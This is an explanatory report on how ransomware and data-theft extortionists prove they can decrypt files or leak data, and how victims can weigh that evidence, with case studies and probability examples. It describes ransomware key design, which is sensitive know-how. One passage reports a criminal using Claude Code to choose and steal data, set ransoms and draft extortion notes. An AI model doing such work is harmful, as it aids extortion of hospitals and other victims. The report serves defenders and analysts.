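# How cyber extortionists prove they can restore, leak or disrupt

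## What an extortionist has to prove and what the victim can check

Ransomware is malicious software that makes a victim's files unreadable so that criminals can charge for restoring them. The earliest known attacks date from the late 1980s. Since about 2019, many groups have also stolen copies of victims' files and threatened to publish them, and some now steal data without locking anything. The term "cyber extortion" covers all these demands, as well as threats to disrupt a service. No court will enforce a deal between an extortionist and a victim, so the victim has to decide, often within days, how far to trust the extortionist's claims.

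*Deception in Double Extortion Ransomware Attacks* (Meurs, Cartwright and colleagues, 2023) reproduces a ransom note that one organisation received. The intruders wrote that they had encrypted its important files and that only their private key would restore them. They added, "We have also downloaded a lot of private data from your network." The organisation had five days to make contact.

An extortion note promises relief if the victim complies and threatens harm if it refuses. Carrying out either one takes both capability and willingness, so the victim faces four questions: can the extortionists restore the files, will they do so once paid, can they publish the data, and will they do so if they are not paid?

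### Capability and willingness

*Dynamics of targeted ransomware negotiation* (2021) distinguishes criminals who deliberately keep the decryption key from those who try to return the data but cannot, because some of the files are permanently lost. The victim is unlikely to discover this damage until after paying.

Both failures appear in Dutch case records. *The Ransomware Pricing Paradox* (Meurs, Cartwright and colleagues, 2025) examined 119 organisations that had paid. Three of them (2.5%) never received a decryption tool, and the criminals broke off contact with all three as soon as the money arrived. Eight more (6.7%) received a tool that at first did not work or worked only in part. For instance, some tools opened only certain file types, or restored files on machines that still would not start. The first group looks like a failure of willingness and the second mostly like a failure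 of capability, though the two are sometimes hard to separate. In a manufacturing case from 2020, the extortionist handed over one key of three, and released the other two after the victim argued that non-delivery would damage the extortionist's reputation. At least nine of the 119 faced a further demand after paying. These counts are probably too low, because victims do not always report what happens after they pay.

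An organisation that means to refuse payment wants to know whether the extortionist will carry out the threat to publish. Police officers told Meurs and colleagues informally that some criminals publish only the data of large organisations, which builds them a reputation for catching prominent victims. An organisation that means to pay wants to know whether the extortionist will then refrain from publishing. When police forces took down LockBit, then a leading ransomware group, in February 2024, they discovered that it had kept data it had promised to delete. Many advisers had recommended payment on the theory that LockBit had a financial interest in keeping its word, according to Coveware's *Adverse cyber extortions are more common than commonly advised* (2026), a quarterly review by a firm that handles such incidents for victims.

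Even a willing extortionist may be unable to keep a promise of secrecy. In June 2026 a group called Icarus stole customer records through the software company Klue. Coveware writes that someone reportedly paid for the records to be deleted, and that it later emerged that a separate criminal group had the victims' names and samples of the data. *Akira doesn’t keep its promises to victims* (Dissent, 2025) relays the case of a business that paid the Akira group $200,000 after repeated assurances of confidentiality. Akira had left its negotiation server unsecured, and a journalist read the whole exchange.

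### How ransomware locks files

Whether an extortionist can restore files depends on who holds the keys. Ransomware combines two kinds of encryption. Symmetric encryption uses one key to lock and unlock data and is fast enough for large files. Public-key encryption uses two keys. Anyone with the public key can lock data, but only the matching private key can unlock it. Because public-key encryption is slow, criminals use it to lock the symmetric keys and use symmetric encryption for most of the data.

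In a common design, the program generates a random symmetric key for each file, encrypts the file with it, and then encrypts that key with a public key. It stores the encrypted key with the file and deletes the unencrypted copy of the key. The victim's computer then holds everything needed for recovery except the private key, which the extortionist has never shared.

*Ransomware*, an overview in *Communications of the ACM*, describes a version with one more layer. On the victim's machine V, the program generates a key pair, pub(V) and priv(V). It encrypts the file with a symmetric key *k*, encrypts *k* with pub(V), and encrypts priv(V) with the attacker's own public key, pub(A). To recover the file, the attacker uses priv(A) to decrypt priv(V), which decrypts *k*, which decrypts the file.

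These keys differ greatly in how much they unlock. If the program generates *k* independently for each file, each *k* opens only that file. The key priv(V) opens everything locked on the victim's machine, and is in effect what a paying victim buys. The key priv(A) would unlock the files of every victim of the same attacker key. An extortionist can therefore unlock a sample file without enabling the victim to unlock the rest. It can even keep the sample's key secret by decrypting the file on its own computer and sending back the readable version.

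Cartwright, Hernandez-Castro and Cartwright (2019) compare this position with kidnapping in *To pay or not*. If the encryption is sound, the victim recovers its files if and only if the criminals return the keys. Some programs that pass for ransomware just destroy files, though, and others contain flaws that let victims recover them without paying. Victims of CryptoLocker, one of the first technically sound examples, got a way to recover their files in 2014, but only because investigators had found the criminals' database, not because the encryption had failed.

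### Theft, and why the victim may not know of it

In the kidnapping model of Cartwright and colleagues, what a victim will pay depends on how much it would lose without the files, which is close to nothing if it has a recent backup. Exfiltration, copying data out of the victim's network, gives the extortionist leverage that backups don't reduce. In double extortion, criminals encrypt the files and also threaten to publish stolen copies. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) describes this as damage to both availability and confidentiality, with the ransom paid for decryption keys and a promise not to publish. The Maze group made the method prominent in 2019, according to Slater-Robins's *The rise of double extortion ransomware*, and by 2021 it was standard among the most active groups.

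Some criminals then dropped the encryption. In 2023 the Cl0p group exploited flaws in MOVEit, a widely used file-transfer program, and took data on about 70 million people without encrypting any files. Other groups copied the approach, but SecurityWeek's *Ransomware Groups May Pivot Back to Encryption as Data Theft Tactics Falter* reports Coveware's view that theft alone no longer pays well. Among Coveware's cases in the second quarter of 2026, 15% of the victims of theft alone paid. In *State of Ransomware 2026*, a survey by the security vendor Sophos, 48% of organisations with encrypted data paid. Coveware's clients and Sophos' respondents are different populations, so the two figures can't be compared precisely. Still, a lower rate for theft alone is what one would expect, because victims can test a decryption tool before paying but can't test a promise to delete stolen data.

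Extortionists still demand much more when they have stolen data as well as encrypted it. In the Dutch records that Meurs and colleagues analysed for their 2023 paper, the average opening demand was about €2.96 million where criminals had taken data and about €467,000 where they had not. Some of that difference must reflect richer victims and more capable attackers, but a group that has only encrypted files still has an obvious reason to claim that it stole them too.

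The victim often cannot check a claim that data was stolen. Intruders favour ordinary web services and cloud storage for moving data out, and Coveware notes that this traffic blends in with a company's normal use of the internet. A spike in outgoing data may suggest theft without showing what was taken. The logs that would show this may never have existed because the monitoring system was misconfigured, a cause that Meurs, Cartwright and Cartwright single out in *Double-sided Information Asymmetry in Double Extortion Ransomware*. The intruders may also have deleted the logs or encrypted them along with everything else. The extortionist, in turn, struggles to estimate what the stolen files are worth to their owner.

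Whether data was stolen can remain unclear long after an attack. Meurs and colleagues had case logs and knew which victims' data had later appeared online, but in 50.4% of cases they still could not tell whether data had been stolen. The Dutch National Cyber Security Centre's *Jaarbeeld Ransomware 2025* has a separate category for "unknown", alongside theft alone, encryption alone and both. Published theft rates therefore vary widely. Slater-Robins cites a Sophos finding that 28% of organisations whose data was encrypted in 2025 also had data stolen, and cautions that smaller firms may lack the means to detect theft. Coveware observed exfiltration in 76% of its cases in the second quarter of 2026, a figure that includes attacks aimed only at stealing data.

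The organisation with the five-day deadline was in this position. It was not confident that the intruders had its data, and it did not pay. No data appeared on the group's leak site, where such groups name victims and publish what they stole. The organisation's doubts were probably justified, but some groups publish selectively, so the absence of a leak does not prove that the intruders had nothing.

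### What a signal is worth

A signal is an action, taken by a party with private information, that may change what the other party believes. The extortionist knows whether it took the data and whether its key works, but the victim sees only what the extortionist chooses to write or send.

Under Bayes' rule, the odds that a claim is true are multiplied by how likely the new evidence would be if the claim were true, divided by how likely it would be if the claim were false. Suppose a company thinks there is a 50% chance that intruders took its data, or odds of 1 to 1. The intruders then send an accurate list of its folders. If 80% of real thieves and 20% of bluffers would send such a list, the odds rise to 4 to 1, which is an 80% chance of theft. If bluffers were just as likely as thieves to send one, the chance would stay at 50%.

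Akira's negotiators send a stock message that is worthless as evidence of data theft. *The Ransomware Pricing Paradox*, by Meurs and colleagues, prints part of a chat that opens with this message, which says the group is preparing a list of the data it took from the network. A few lines later, the negotiator admits that the group took no data. A chat from February 2026 opens with nearly the same message, and there the group did produce a list and return files from it. Akira's staff evidently send the message to everyone, so a victim that receives it has no reason to think data theft more or less likely.

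### Where the proof step falls

The February 2026 chat, which the tracking site ransomware.live publishes as *Negotiation Chat — Akira*, shows the usual steps. After the victim made contact, Akira asked whether the person writing had authority to negotiate. It then sent a list of the files it said it had stolen, put the total at 161 GB, and offered two demonstrations. The victim could pick two or three files from the list, and Akira would send them back to prove it had them. The victim could also submit two or three encrypted files for test decryption, in which the attacker unlocks a small sample for free before payment.

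Akira first sent back stolen files, then named a price of $5 million and carried out a test decryption. The two sides went through a second round of test files while bargaining the price down to $4.5 million. When the victim asked for a price without the decryption tool, Akira quoted $1.2 million, later reduced to $1.15 million, for the remaining items: evidence of deletion, a report on the network's weaknesses and a guarantee against future attacks. The victim kept asking for time, and Akira listed the company on its leak site. The site records no payment.

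Akira cut its $4.5 million demand by $3.3 million when the deal no longer included the one item that the victim could test. Part of the cut may have been an ordinary concession to a buyer who was losing interest, but Akira clearly did not expect to get much for assurances alone.

The order varies. In another chat on ransomware.live, the group named its price first, and the victim replied that its executives wanted to know whether the group could repair their servers. In a third chat on the site, the victim chose stolen files to inspect, accepted the offer of a decryption test, and then asked what deletion alone would cost. Negotiations typically last from several days to a week or two, according to *Ransomware negotiations* (2026), a guide from the threat intelligence company Intel 471. Several groups offer free test files in the ransom note itself. In all of these exchanges, proof comes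 before payment, but anything that depends on the group's willingness to keep its word comes afterward.

People who study or conduct these negotiations disagree about how much the demonstrations prove. Some consider them good evidence, since only someone with the right key should be able to unlock a properly encrypted file. The board of the company in the February chat accepted that the returned files were genuine. Intel 471 advises security chiefs to treat a successful test as a checkpoint but not as reassurance, because a few small files show little about how fast or how completely the tool will work on a whole network. Meurs and colleagues are even warier of claims of theft, because in their model criminals tend to make them whether or not they stole anything.

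Proof may also weaken the extortionist's position. One organisation in the same Dutch records received a list of the files the criminals had taken, reviewed it and decided the data was not important. It also had backups, so it refused to pay, and the criminals published the files.

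## The case that test decryption proves the files can be restored

Test decryption is the only part of an extortionist's offer that a victim can try before paying. If the encryption has no flaw, an extortionist who returns a locked file in readable form must hold a key to that file, and has already done for it what they offer to do for the rest if paid.

Under Bayes' rule, the test is strong evidence because people without the key almost always fail it. Suppose someone with the key passes 95% of the time, allowing for the odd corrupted file, and someone without it passes one time in a thousand. A pass then multiplies the odds that the extortionist has the key by 950, so a victim who was 50% sure should become about 99.9% sure. The accurate folder list in the earlier example multiplied the odds by only four.

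A test decryption is good evidence that the other files can be restored only if the victim chooses the file. WannaCry, a ransomware worm that spread around the world in May 2017, offered to decrypt ten files as a free demonstration. According to Check Point Research's *WannaCry Paid Time Off*, the program handled those ten files with a separate routine. Unlocking the rest required a private key that only the criminals could supply. Sophos' *WCry Ransomware Analysis* adds that the program chose the demonstration files at random and decrypted them with a key embedded in its own code. The demonstration would therefore have worked on any infected computer, whether or not the criminals could unlock the other files.

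A flaw in the encryption doesn't necessarily undermine a test decryption as proof, because an impostor who can use the flaw to pass the test can probably restore the other files too. A specialist working for the victim probably can as well. The Prometheus ransomware, for example, generated its keys from a starting value that depended partly on how long the computer had been running. IBM's *From Thanos to Prometheus* recounts how the company's researchers found that value easy enough to guess and wrote a working decryptor for a victim. *Decrypting Encrypted files from Akira Ransomware* describes an attempt to recover the keys of a 2024 Akira variant by guessing the timestamps used to generate them.

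A group that copied files before locking them could return the stolen original and call it a decryption, which would be an easy way to hide that it had lost the key. This is harder to rule out, but the victim can guard against it by sending a file that staff changed shortly before the attack, or one from a machine with no sign of data theft.

### From free trials to a standard offer

Extortionists offered free decryption well before they demanded millions. In 2016 the Finnish security company F-Secure had a non-technical employee pose as "Christine Walters", a fictional victim who knew little about computers, and deal with five ransomware families. F-Secure's *3 Surprising Things You Didn’t Know About Ransomware* explains that the criminals have an interest in good service because victims who don't expect to get their files back won't pay. Infosecurity Magazine's *Ransomware Service Staff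 Offer Victims Discounts* names the families as Jigsaw, Cerber, TorrentLocker, Shade and Cryptomix, and lists free trial decryption among the features F-Secure assessed. Security Buyer's *Ransomware study explores “Customer Journey” of retrieving files* cites "free trials", help pages and support staff as ways these groups resembled legitimate businesses. Cerber, for example, let victims decrypt one file of their choice.

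Cryptomix made the highest opening demand in the experiment, only three bitcoin, or about $1,900. In the later Akira chat that Meurs and colleagues print, the price is $1,000,000, roughly 500 times higher. The free sample in that chat, two or three encrypted files of up to 10 MB, is barely larger than those in the experiment.

In that chat, the group had only decryption to sell. The negotiator admitted that the group had taken no data. When the victim still asked which files the group had, the negotiator repeated that it had none and asked for a counteroffer. With no data to publish, the group could get the $1,000,000 only if the victim believed it could unlock the files, and the test was the only evidence it offered.

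Intel 471 finds similar offers in the ransom notes of Akira, LeakNet, LockBit and Nova, usually for two or three files. A newer program, VECT, first appeared on a criminal forum in December 2025. Its ransom note, reproduced in Check Point Research's *VECT* (2026), contains a promise to decrypt "up to 4 small files" as a sample.

Groups have good commercial reasons to limit the sample. The amount a victim will pay depends on how much it would lose without the files that are still locked. Suppose a company would lose $3 million if it never recovered anything, including $2.5 million from the loss of one customer database. If the group unlocks that database for free, paying the ransom can save the company at most $500,000. A limit on the number of files stops the victim from recovering its data a few files at a time, and probably also saves the group's staff some work. A limit on file size is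 a convenient way to exclude valuable files. A negotiator can see how large a file is without opening it, and a company's most valuable files, such as databases and the disk images of virtual machines, tend to be very large. Since ransomware can give each file its own key, the group can decrypt a few small files without helping the victim unlock the rest.

### What a test is worth when some extortionists are fake

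Fang, Xu and Zhao (2020), in *Should the Ransomware be Paid?*, model a victim facing one of two types of extortionist. A genuine extortionist returns the files after payment, while a fake one never does because it makes its money in other ways, such as mining cryptocurrency on the victim's computer or stealing passwords. The victim cannot tell which type it faces and knows only the probability *p* that the extortionist is genuine.

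Let *x* be the value of the files to the victim and *r* the ransom. A victim that discards the files loses *x*. A victim that pays loses *r* for certain, and with probability 1 − *p* it loses the files as well:

expected loss from paying = *r* + (1 − *p*)*x*

Paying is better than discarding the files only if *x* > *r*/*p*, where *x* is the value of the files, *r* is the ransom and *p* is the probability that the extortionist is genuine. If the ransom is $1 million and half of all extortionists are genuine, the files have to be worth more than $2 million. If 90% are genuine, the files have to be worth more than about $1.1 million.

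At any given ransom, the fake type earns more than the genuine one, because victims respond to both in the same way and the fake type also has its other income. Fang and colleagues conclude that fake ransomware may be more common than people expect. That conclusion depends on the assumptions that each attack is a one-off, so a fake extortionist loses no future business by cheating, and that the victim has no way to test the extortionist. In the model, the victim can also try to crack the encryption before deciding whether to pay. The payoff for this option leaves out the loss of the files when cracking fails and the victim then decides not to pay, so the model overstates the value of cracking. This error does not affect the comparison between paying and discarding.

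A test decryption would raise *p* by an amount that depends on how many of the fake extortionists can't decrypt the files and how many can but won't. Suppose that 50% of extortionists are genuine, 30% cannot decrypt anything, and 20% hold the key but will disappear once they have the money. A successful test rules out the 30%, so *p* rises from 50% to 50/70, or about 71%. For a ransom of $1 million, the files would then need to be worth $1.4 million, rather than $2 million, for paying to be worthwhile. The test helps this victim considerably, even though it does nothing to identify the extortionists who can restore the files but won't.

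*Dynamics of targeted ransomware negotiation* instead assumes that the extortionist always tries to return the data, but that the key works only with probability β, which depends on how much the criminals invested in their software. A victim facing both risks should pay only if *x* > *r*/(*p*β), assuming the risks are independent. With *p* at 71% and β at 90%, the files in the example have to be worth more than about $1.56 million. The victim's negotiator may be able to estimate β from earlier cases involving the same ransomware. Otherwise, the victim has to judge from its few test files.

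### From a few files to all of them

Suppose ransomware has damaged 5% of a victim's files beyond repair. If the victim picks three files at random for the test, the chance that all three come back intact is 0.95³, or about 86%, so the test will usually miss the damage.

If all *n* test files are restored, the 95% upper bound on the share of files that cannot be restored is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*). If the true share were that high, all *n* tests would succeed only one time in twenty. For three files the bound is 63%, so a victim that knows nothing else about the ransomware cannot confidently rule out that more than half of its files are lost. Lowering the bound to 5% would take about 59 successful tests.

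| Random files tested, all restored | Chance of this result if 5% of files are damaged | 95% upper bound on the damage rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 95% |
| 3 | 86% | 63% |
| 10 | 60% | 26% |
| 30 | 21% | 10% |
| 59 | 5% | 5% |

No group will decrypt 59 files for free, and even 59 would be reassuring only if they were a random sample. Test files aren't random, because the extortionist requires them to be small. The figures also measure the number of files, not their value. If the damaged 5% includes the main database, the victim may have lost most of what it wanted to buy back.

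Decrypting a small test file can badly mislead a VECT victim, because small files can be restored and large ones cannot be fully restored. For any file above 128 KB, the program encrypts four pieces of up to 32 KB, one at the start of each quarter of the file. Each piece gets its own nonce, a random number that decryption requires along with the key. The program overwrites each nonce with the next and saves only the fourth, so nobody, including the group, can decrypt the first three pieces. Files of 128 KB or less get a single nonce, which the program saves, so they decrypt perfectly.

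A victim that sent VECT four 100 KB files would probably get all four back, but after paying it would find that the decryptor could not properly restore its databases, backups and most of its office documents. Small files would decrypt whether or not large ones could, so the test would be no evidence that large files could be restored. Including a single 1 MB spreadsheet would have exposed the problem. Check Point Research found the flaw in every publicly available version and treats it as a programming error, so the group may have believed it could restore the files.

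Ryuk also treated large files differently, encrypting only parts of any file larger than about 54 MB in order to work faster, according to Trend Micro's *Bug in Ryuk Ransomware’s Decryptor Can Lead to Loss of Data*. A bug in its decryptor could leave some files incompletely restored. A test with a 10 MB limit, like Akira's, would miss any fault that affects only files that large.

Damage can also depend on what happened on a particular machine. GuidePoint Security's *Hazard Ransomware A Successful Broken Encryptor Story* describes a victim that obtained a decryptor from the Hazard group but could not restore all of its files with it. The Hazard program encrypts parts of a file, adds a footer containing an initialization vector (a random value that decryption needs as well as the key), and then renames the file to mark it as done. On some systems the intruders had started two copies of the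 program within seconds of each other, so the second copy could re-encrypt a file that the first had encrypted but not yet renamed.

This left some files with only 13 of the 16 initialization vector bytes that the decryptor needed. GuidePoint's staff tried to explain the fault to the group, which sent back an earlier decryptor under a new name and ignored further questions. GuidePoint's staff then altered the decryptor to try every possible value of the three missing bytes, about 16.8 million combinations, and recovered the data. They could do this only because they had copied the encrypted files before running the decryptor, which might otherwise have damaged them further.

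The group failed in this case even though it had the key, and a test on an ordinary file from an unaffected machine would probably have succeeded. But the investigators had seen warning signs before they received the decryptor. The intruders had run several encryption programs on the same systems, and some files had more than one footer. GuidePoint Security recommends asking the extortionist to decrypt these files. If 5% of the files have a double footer, a victim who picks three test files at random will miss them all 86% of the time, whereas deliberately sending one of them tests the suspected fault directly.

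### What happened to victims who paid

Statistics from past cases are more encouraging than the 63% bound. About 91% of the 119 paying organisations in the Dutch records had no recorded problem with decryption, and only 2.5% never received a key. If we assume that only the victims who never received a key met a fake extortionist, *p* in the model of Fang and colleagues is about 97.5%, and the files need to be worth only about 3% more than the ransom for payment to be worthwhile.

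A delay can be expensive even when the victim gets its files back. One service company in the records paid about €300,000, with no discount, after two hours of negotiation. It then waited two more days for a working key and was out of action for nine days in total. A crude count would still include it among the companies that got their files back.

The 119 organisations all decided to pay, some presumably because a test had gone well or because an adviser trusted the extortionists. Organisations that saw a test fail would mostly have refused to pay, so they don't appear in the sample. The share of extortionists who can't or won't restore files could therefore be higher overall than among those who were paid. The attacks also date from 2019 to 2023, before programs such as VECT existed.

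The records don't show how much the tests themselves contributed. Meurs and colleagues list the credibility of decryption among the factors they could not measure systematically, so they cannot compare payers who ran a test with payers who did not. A victim's confidence after a successful test should probably come mostly from what happened to the group's earlier victims. Decrypting three files can confirm that the extortionist can decrypt something, but it adds little to what is already known from the group's record about the other files. If the group has no record, the victim is left with the 63% bound.

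### Possession of the key

Someone who defends test decryption can answer that these objections expect too much of a test, which is meant only to show that the extortionist holds the key. The victim has to investigate separately whether the tool will restore every file on every machine, by examining the ransomware and asking people who have dealt with the group before.

This is a good reply. On the narrower question, one well-chosen file is close to conclusive, and the sampling calculation is irrelevant. A failed test is also very informative, because an extortionist that cannot restore even one file the victim chose gives the victim a strong reason not to pay for decryption, before the victim has paid anything. GuidePoint Security's *Awkward Adolescence*, which covers small and little-known groups, recommends a trial decryption especially when the criminals are using a leaked copy of someone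 else's ransomware. Such groups may not understand their tools well enough to fix them.

The reply holds only if a single key decrypts all the files. Phobos, a cheap ransomware product that many unconnected criminals use, often creates a different key for each device or directory. Decrypting a file from one laptop then shows only that the extortionist can unlock that laptop, or even just one directory on it. A victim of such a program should first check whether the ransomware uses separate keys, and should choose test files from across the machines it most needs.

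Separate keys also give the extortionist something to hold back. In a case that GuidePoint Security handled, a group calling itself DATAF LOCKER agreed on $150,000, half of its opening demand. After payment it supplied a decryptor for the victim's Windows virtual machines and asked the victim to confirm that it worked, which it did. The group then demanded another $150,000 for the remaining decryptors, saying the agreed price had covered only one set of keys. In 2021, an organisation in the Dutch records paid about €10,000, but the extortionist then claimed that this was the price per server and asked for roughly €1.3 million more. The organisation refused and spent between €2.5 million and €3.5 million on recovery.

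The victim of DATAF LOCKER had a complete, working decryptor for part of its network, not just a few sample files, so it had good reason to believe that the group could unlock the rest. The group relied on that belief when it asked for the second payment.

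## The case that samples and internal details prove the data was stolen

An extortionist who successfully decrypts a test file may still have stolen nothing. To make a threat to publish believable, the extortionist has to show that they have the victim's files, and the obvious way is to send some of them back. The argument for trusting this evidence is that nobody can return a confidential file without having obtained it somehow.

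How much the victim can conclude depends on what the extortionist shows and who chose it. The table lists the usual evidence from weakest to strongest.

| Evidence | What it rules out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A bare claim of theft | Almost nothing | Whether the extortionist has any data |
| The victim's name on a leak site | A group unwilling to make the claim in public | Whether the group has any data, and whether it copied the claim from someone else |
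| An accurate file listing | An outsider who never saw the folders | Whether anyone copied the files, when, and from whose system |
| Samples the extortionist chose | An extortionist with no data | The age and source of the data, and how much more there is |
| Files the victim chose | An extortionist with only a few files | How many copies exist, and who else has one |

A claim of theft in a ransom note may be stock text, as in the Akira chats. WatchGuard's *DeadLock Ransomware Group Embeds Data Leak Site Within Ransom Note* compares successive notes from DeadLock, a group that appeared in mid-2025. The note of June 27, 2025 mentions only encryption, while the note of July 17 also claims that the group stole data. The first victim on DeadLock's leak site dates from February 11, 2026. DeadLock may well have begun stealing data in July 2025, but a victim could not tell from that month's note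 whether the group had started stealing data or had only changed the note's wording.

A name on a leak site is slightly better evidence, since a group that lies in public risks an embarrassing denial, but some groups take that risk. After the February 2024 takedown, LockBit built a new leak site and padded it with earlier victims. It also took credit for attacks that used other groups' ransomware, according to the National Crime Agency's *LockBit leader unmasked and sanctioned*.

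An intruder can list the files on a server without copying them, so an accurate file listing shows only that someone saw the victim's folders. Copying 161 GB, the amount Akira claimed in the February 2026 chat, takes much longer than listing the files and is more likely to set off an alarm.

Samples show whether the extortionist has any data. But if the extortionist picked them, they may be old, and they may be all the data the extortionist has. A site called LeakedData appeared in December 2024 with 41 supposed victims, including the hotel company Marriott. According to Cyjax's *Living Up to Its Name*, it is unclear whether the Marriott files were new or came from breaches in 2018, 2020 or 2022. The site gave no contact details, so it is also unclear how a victim could have paid.

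The victim can remove many of these doubts by choosing the files. An extortionist with only a handful of documents probably won't have the one the victim names, and one with only old data won't have a recent document. Choosing at random also helps the victim estimate how many of the listed files the extortionist holds. If the victim picks three files at random from a listing and gets all three back, it can be 95% confident that the extortionist holds at least 37% of the listed files. With ten out of ten, the figure rises to 74%.

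An intruder who is still inside the network could fetch the requested file on demand, so the test is good evidence of an earlier theft only once the victim has cut off access. The file also shouldn't be too new. *Maze Ransomware*, a briefing from the US health department (HHS), describes a typical Maze attack in which the intruders steal data in the second week and launch the ransomware in the third. A real thief might therefore be unable to produce a document that staff wrote the day before the encryption.

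### A worked example

As an illustration, a company with encrypted files might think there is a 60% chance that the intruders also stole data. That starting estimate is plausible because *Ransomware Under Pressure* (Sadayappan, Riddle and colleagues, 2026) found confirmed or suspected theft in about 77% of the ransomware intrusions that Google's Mandiant unit investigated in 2025, up from 57% in 2024.

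The extortionist then sends an accurate file listing. Suppose 90% of real thieves would do this, and 30% of pretenders could do it too, because they had looked around the network without copying anything. The probability of theft becomes:

(0.6 × 0.9) / (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.3) = 0.54 / 0.66 ≈ 0.82

Suppose the company had instead named a file and received it, which 90% of thieves and only 1% of pretenders could manage:

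(0.6 × 0.9) / (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.01) = 0.54 / 0.544 ≈ 0.99

If the extortionist had failed to return the file, the probability would have fallen from 0.6 to 0.13.

If a company receives both the listing and the file, the probability stays at about 0.99. Anyone who can return a chosen file could almost certainly have produced the listing too, so the listing adds very little once the file has arrived. Applying the two updates in turn would give 0.998, but would count some of the evidence twice.

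The result depends most on the share of pretenders who could pass. If 10% of them could return the chosen file, rather than 1%, the result would drop to 0.93. The 1% figure is realistic if the company wants to know whether the extortionist has a copy of its data, because hardly anyone without one could return a file the company chose. It may be too low if the company wants to know whether the extortionist broke into its network, because a pretender could have bought data from an old theft or stolen it from a supplier.

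### Genuine files from an unexpected source

Both things have happened, and the same young man in Massachusetts was involved each time. The US Department of Justice's *United States of America v. Matthew D. Lane* (2025) sets out the charges against him. In April 2024 Lane demanded $200,000 from a US telecommunications company in return for not leaking its customer data. The company asked for samples. Lane told an accomplice that he would provide them and, minutes later, that he had sent them.

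The samples came from real stolen data, but an unknown person had taken it in October 2022, about 18 months earlier. A company that treated the samples as proof of a new break-in would have searched its network for an intruder who might have left long before. The age of the data mattered much less to the ransom decision, because Lane could publish the customer records whether or not he had stolen them.

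The second case involved PowerSchool, which sells software that schools use to keep student records. In May 2025, several school districts received extortion demands along with samples of data. PowerSchool (2025) found that the samples matched data stolen from its own systems in December 2024. A district that received accurate records of its students might have wrongly assumed that someone had broken into the district's own network.

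The match suggested that PowerSchool was dealing with an old theft and not a new one. Samples can therefore help date and trace a theft if the victim or its supplier has good records of what left its systems, but they are much less help in identifying the sender.

### Finances, insurance and AI-written demands

An extortionist can also offer internal facts as proof, such as the company's cash reserves or its cyber insurance limit. Sadayappan and colleagues describe intruders who searched a victim's network for "passport," "i9" (a US form that proves a worker's right to employment) and "cyber insurance." They think it plausible that the intruders wanted the insurance policy in order to decide how much to demand.

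An exact insurance policy limit is about as informative as one sample that the extortionist chose. It shows that someone saw the policy, or an email about it, but not that they copied anything else. The insurer, the broker or a former employee could also be the source. The victim's revenue figure is much weaker evidence, because many companies publish their accounts.

To use internal details this way, someone has to read the stolen files, and criminals have begun to give that work to AI. In August 2025, Anthropic (2025), which develops the Claude models, reported on a criminal operation it calls GTG-2002. The criminal used Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for writing and running software, to steal data and extort money from at least 17 organisations, including health care providers and emergency services (The Japan Times, 2025).

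According to The Hacker News (2025), the criminal let Claude decide which data to take. Claude then sorted the stolen material and extracted thousands of individual records with addresses, financial information and medical histories. It analysed the victims' financial data to set ransoms of $75,000 to $500,000, and drafted a tailored note for each victim. The notes appeared on the victims' machines, and Anthropic called them "visually alarming", as quoted in Security Boulevard's *Anthropic Report Shows Bad Actors Abusing Claude in Attacks* (2025).

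Some ransomware services have since advertised similar features to the criminals who rent them. Sadayappan and colleagues list three. GLOBAL reportedly has an AI-assisted chat that analyses victims and helps with communications, CHAOS purportedly has a built-in chatbot whose purpose is unclear, and BERT allegedly uses AI to find pressure points in a victim's data. Sadayappan and colleagues hedge all three descriptions, and none is evidence that the features work well.

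A note that discusses a company's unpublished accounts is still good evidence that the extortionist has those accounts. Since the GTG-2002 case, it is no longer much evidence of a large group with staff to read them, because one criminal with an AI tool evidently did that work for many victims in a short time. Polished writing is even weaker evidence, because a language model can write a fluent and specific-looking demand from a company's website and annual report. Only facts that an outsider could not have known help to show that data was stolen.

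### Maze and the rise of leak sites

Before late 2019, victims had good reason to doubt threats of publication even when the extortionist clearly had their data. Lawrence Abrams, founder of the security site BleepingComputer, told KrebsOnSecurity (2019) that extortionists had been making such threats for years but "never actually carried out their threats." Some had shown companies that they knew internal secrets from reading the files.

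In November 2019 the Maze group attacked Allied Universal, a US security company, and demanded $2.3 million, according to OODA Loop's *Allied Universal Breached by Maze Ransomware, Stolen Data Leaked*. When the company missed the deadline, Maze published almost 700 MB of its files. Dissent (2019), writing under the same title, reported the group's claim that this was only 10% of what it had taken and that it would publish the rest.

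By publishing part of Allied Universal's data, Maze let anyone check that it had those files and showed that it was willing to carry out its threats. The company still had something to lose by refusing to pay, because most of the stolen data was supposedly unpublished. The only evidence that the published files were 10% of the total was Maze's own claim.

In mid-December Maze opened a public website that named eight companies that had refused to pay. For each, it listed the date of infection, several stolen documents, how much data Maze claimed to have taken, and the names and network addresses of the infected servers. KrebsOnSecurity confirmed that at least one of the companies had recently suffered a Maze attack that the press had not yet reported. The server details were good evidence that Maze had been inside the network, and the documents were good evidence that it had copied some data,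 but nothing on the site supported the amounts it claimed.

Maze courted journalists and researchers so that victims who hesitated to pay could easily look up its reputation, according to Sophos' *Nuclear missile contractor hacked in Maze ransomware attack*. Other groups followed quickly. The leader of REvil, another large ransomware operation, had announced a similar plan days before Maze's site appeared. According to a BakerHostetler lawyer cited in Dissent's (2020) *More Ransomware Gangs Threaten Victims With Data Leaking*, extortionists had claimed by August 2020 to have stolen data in at least 25% of the ransomware cases the law firm had helped investigate.

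Leak sites also made it harder for victims to deny a theft to others. US health care providers could avoid reporting a ransomware attack to the government if they had forensic evidence that nobody had taken or accessed patient data. A few patient records on a leak site would contradict that evidence.

Partial publication is now a standard stage of extortion. According to Cyjax, a group usually threatens to announce the attack on its site, then posts file trees or samples as proof, and may start a countdown to the release of everything. *Analyzing Concentration, Temporal Routines and Targeting in Public Ransomware Leak Site Data* (Müller and Yannikos, 2026) covers 27,629 posts by 325 groups up to March 2026. Fifteen groups accounted for more than half of the posts. The groups posted about half as much on weekend days as on weekdays, perhaps because they work on weekdays themselves or because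 they want the victim's managers to be at work when the post appears.

### What a listing is worth now

Sadayappan and colleagues report that the number of posts rose by almost 50% in 2025, but they warn against treating posts as a count of attacks. Groups typically post only victims that refused to negotiate or broke off talks, so the number of posts can rise without any increase in attacks if fewer victims pay.

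Some posts are also false. Sadayappan and colleagues saw criminals, including those behind the Babuk 2.0 site, invent or exaggerate attacks and repost old claims. FunkSec listed more victims than any other group between December 2024 and January 2025, but many of its attacks seem to have been minor website break-ins. A company listed by such a group may have lost only what was on its public web server.

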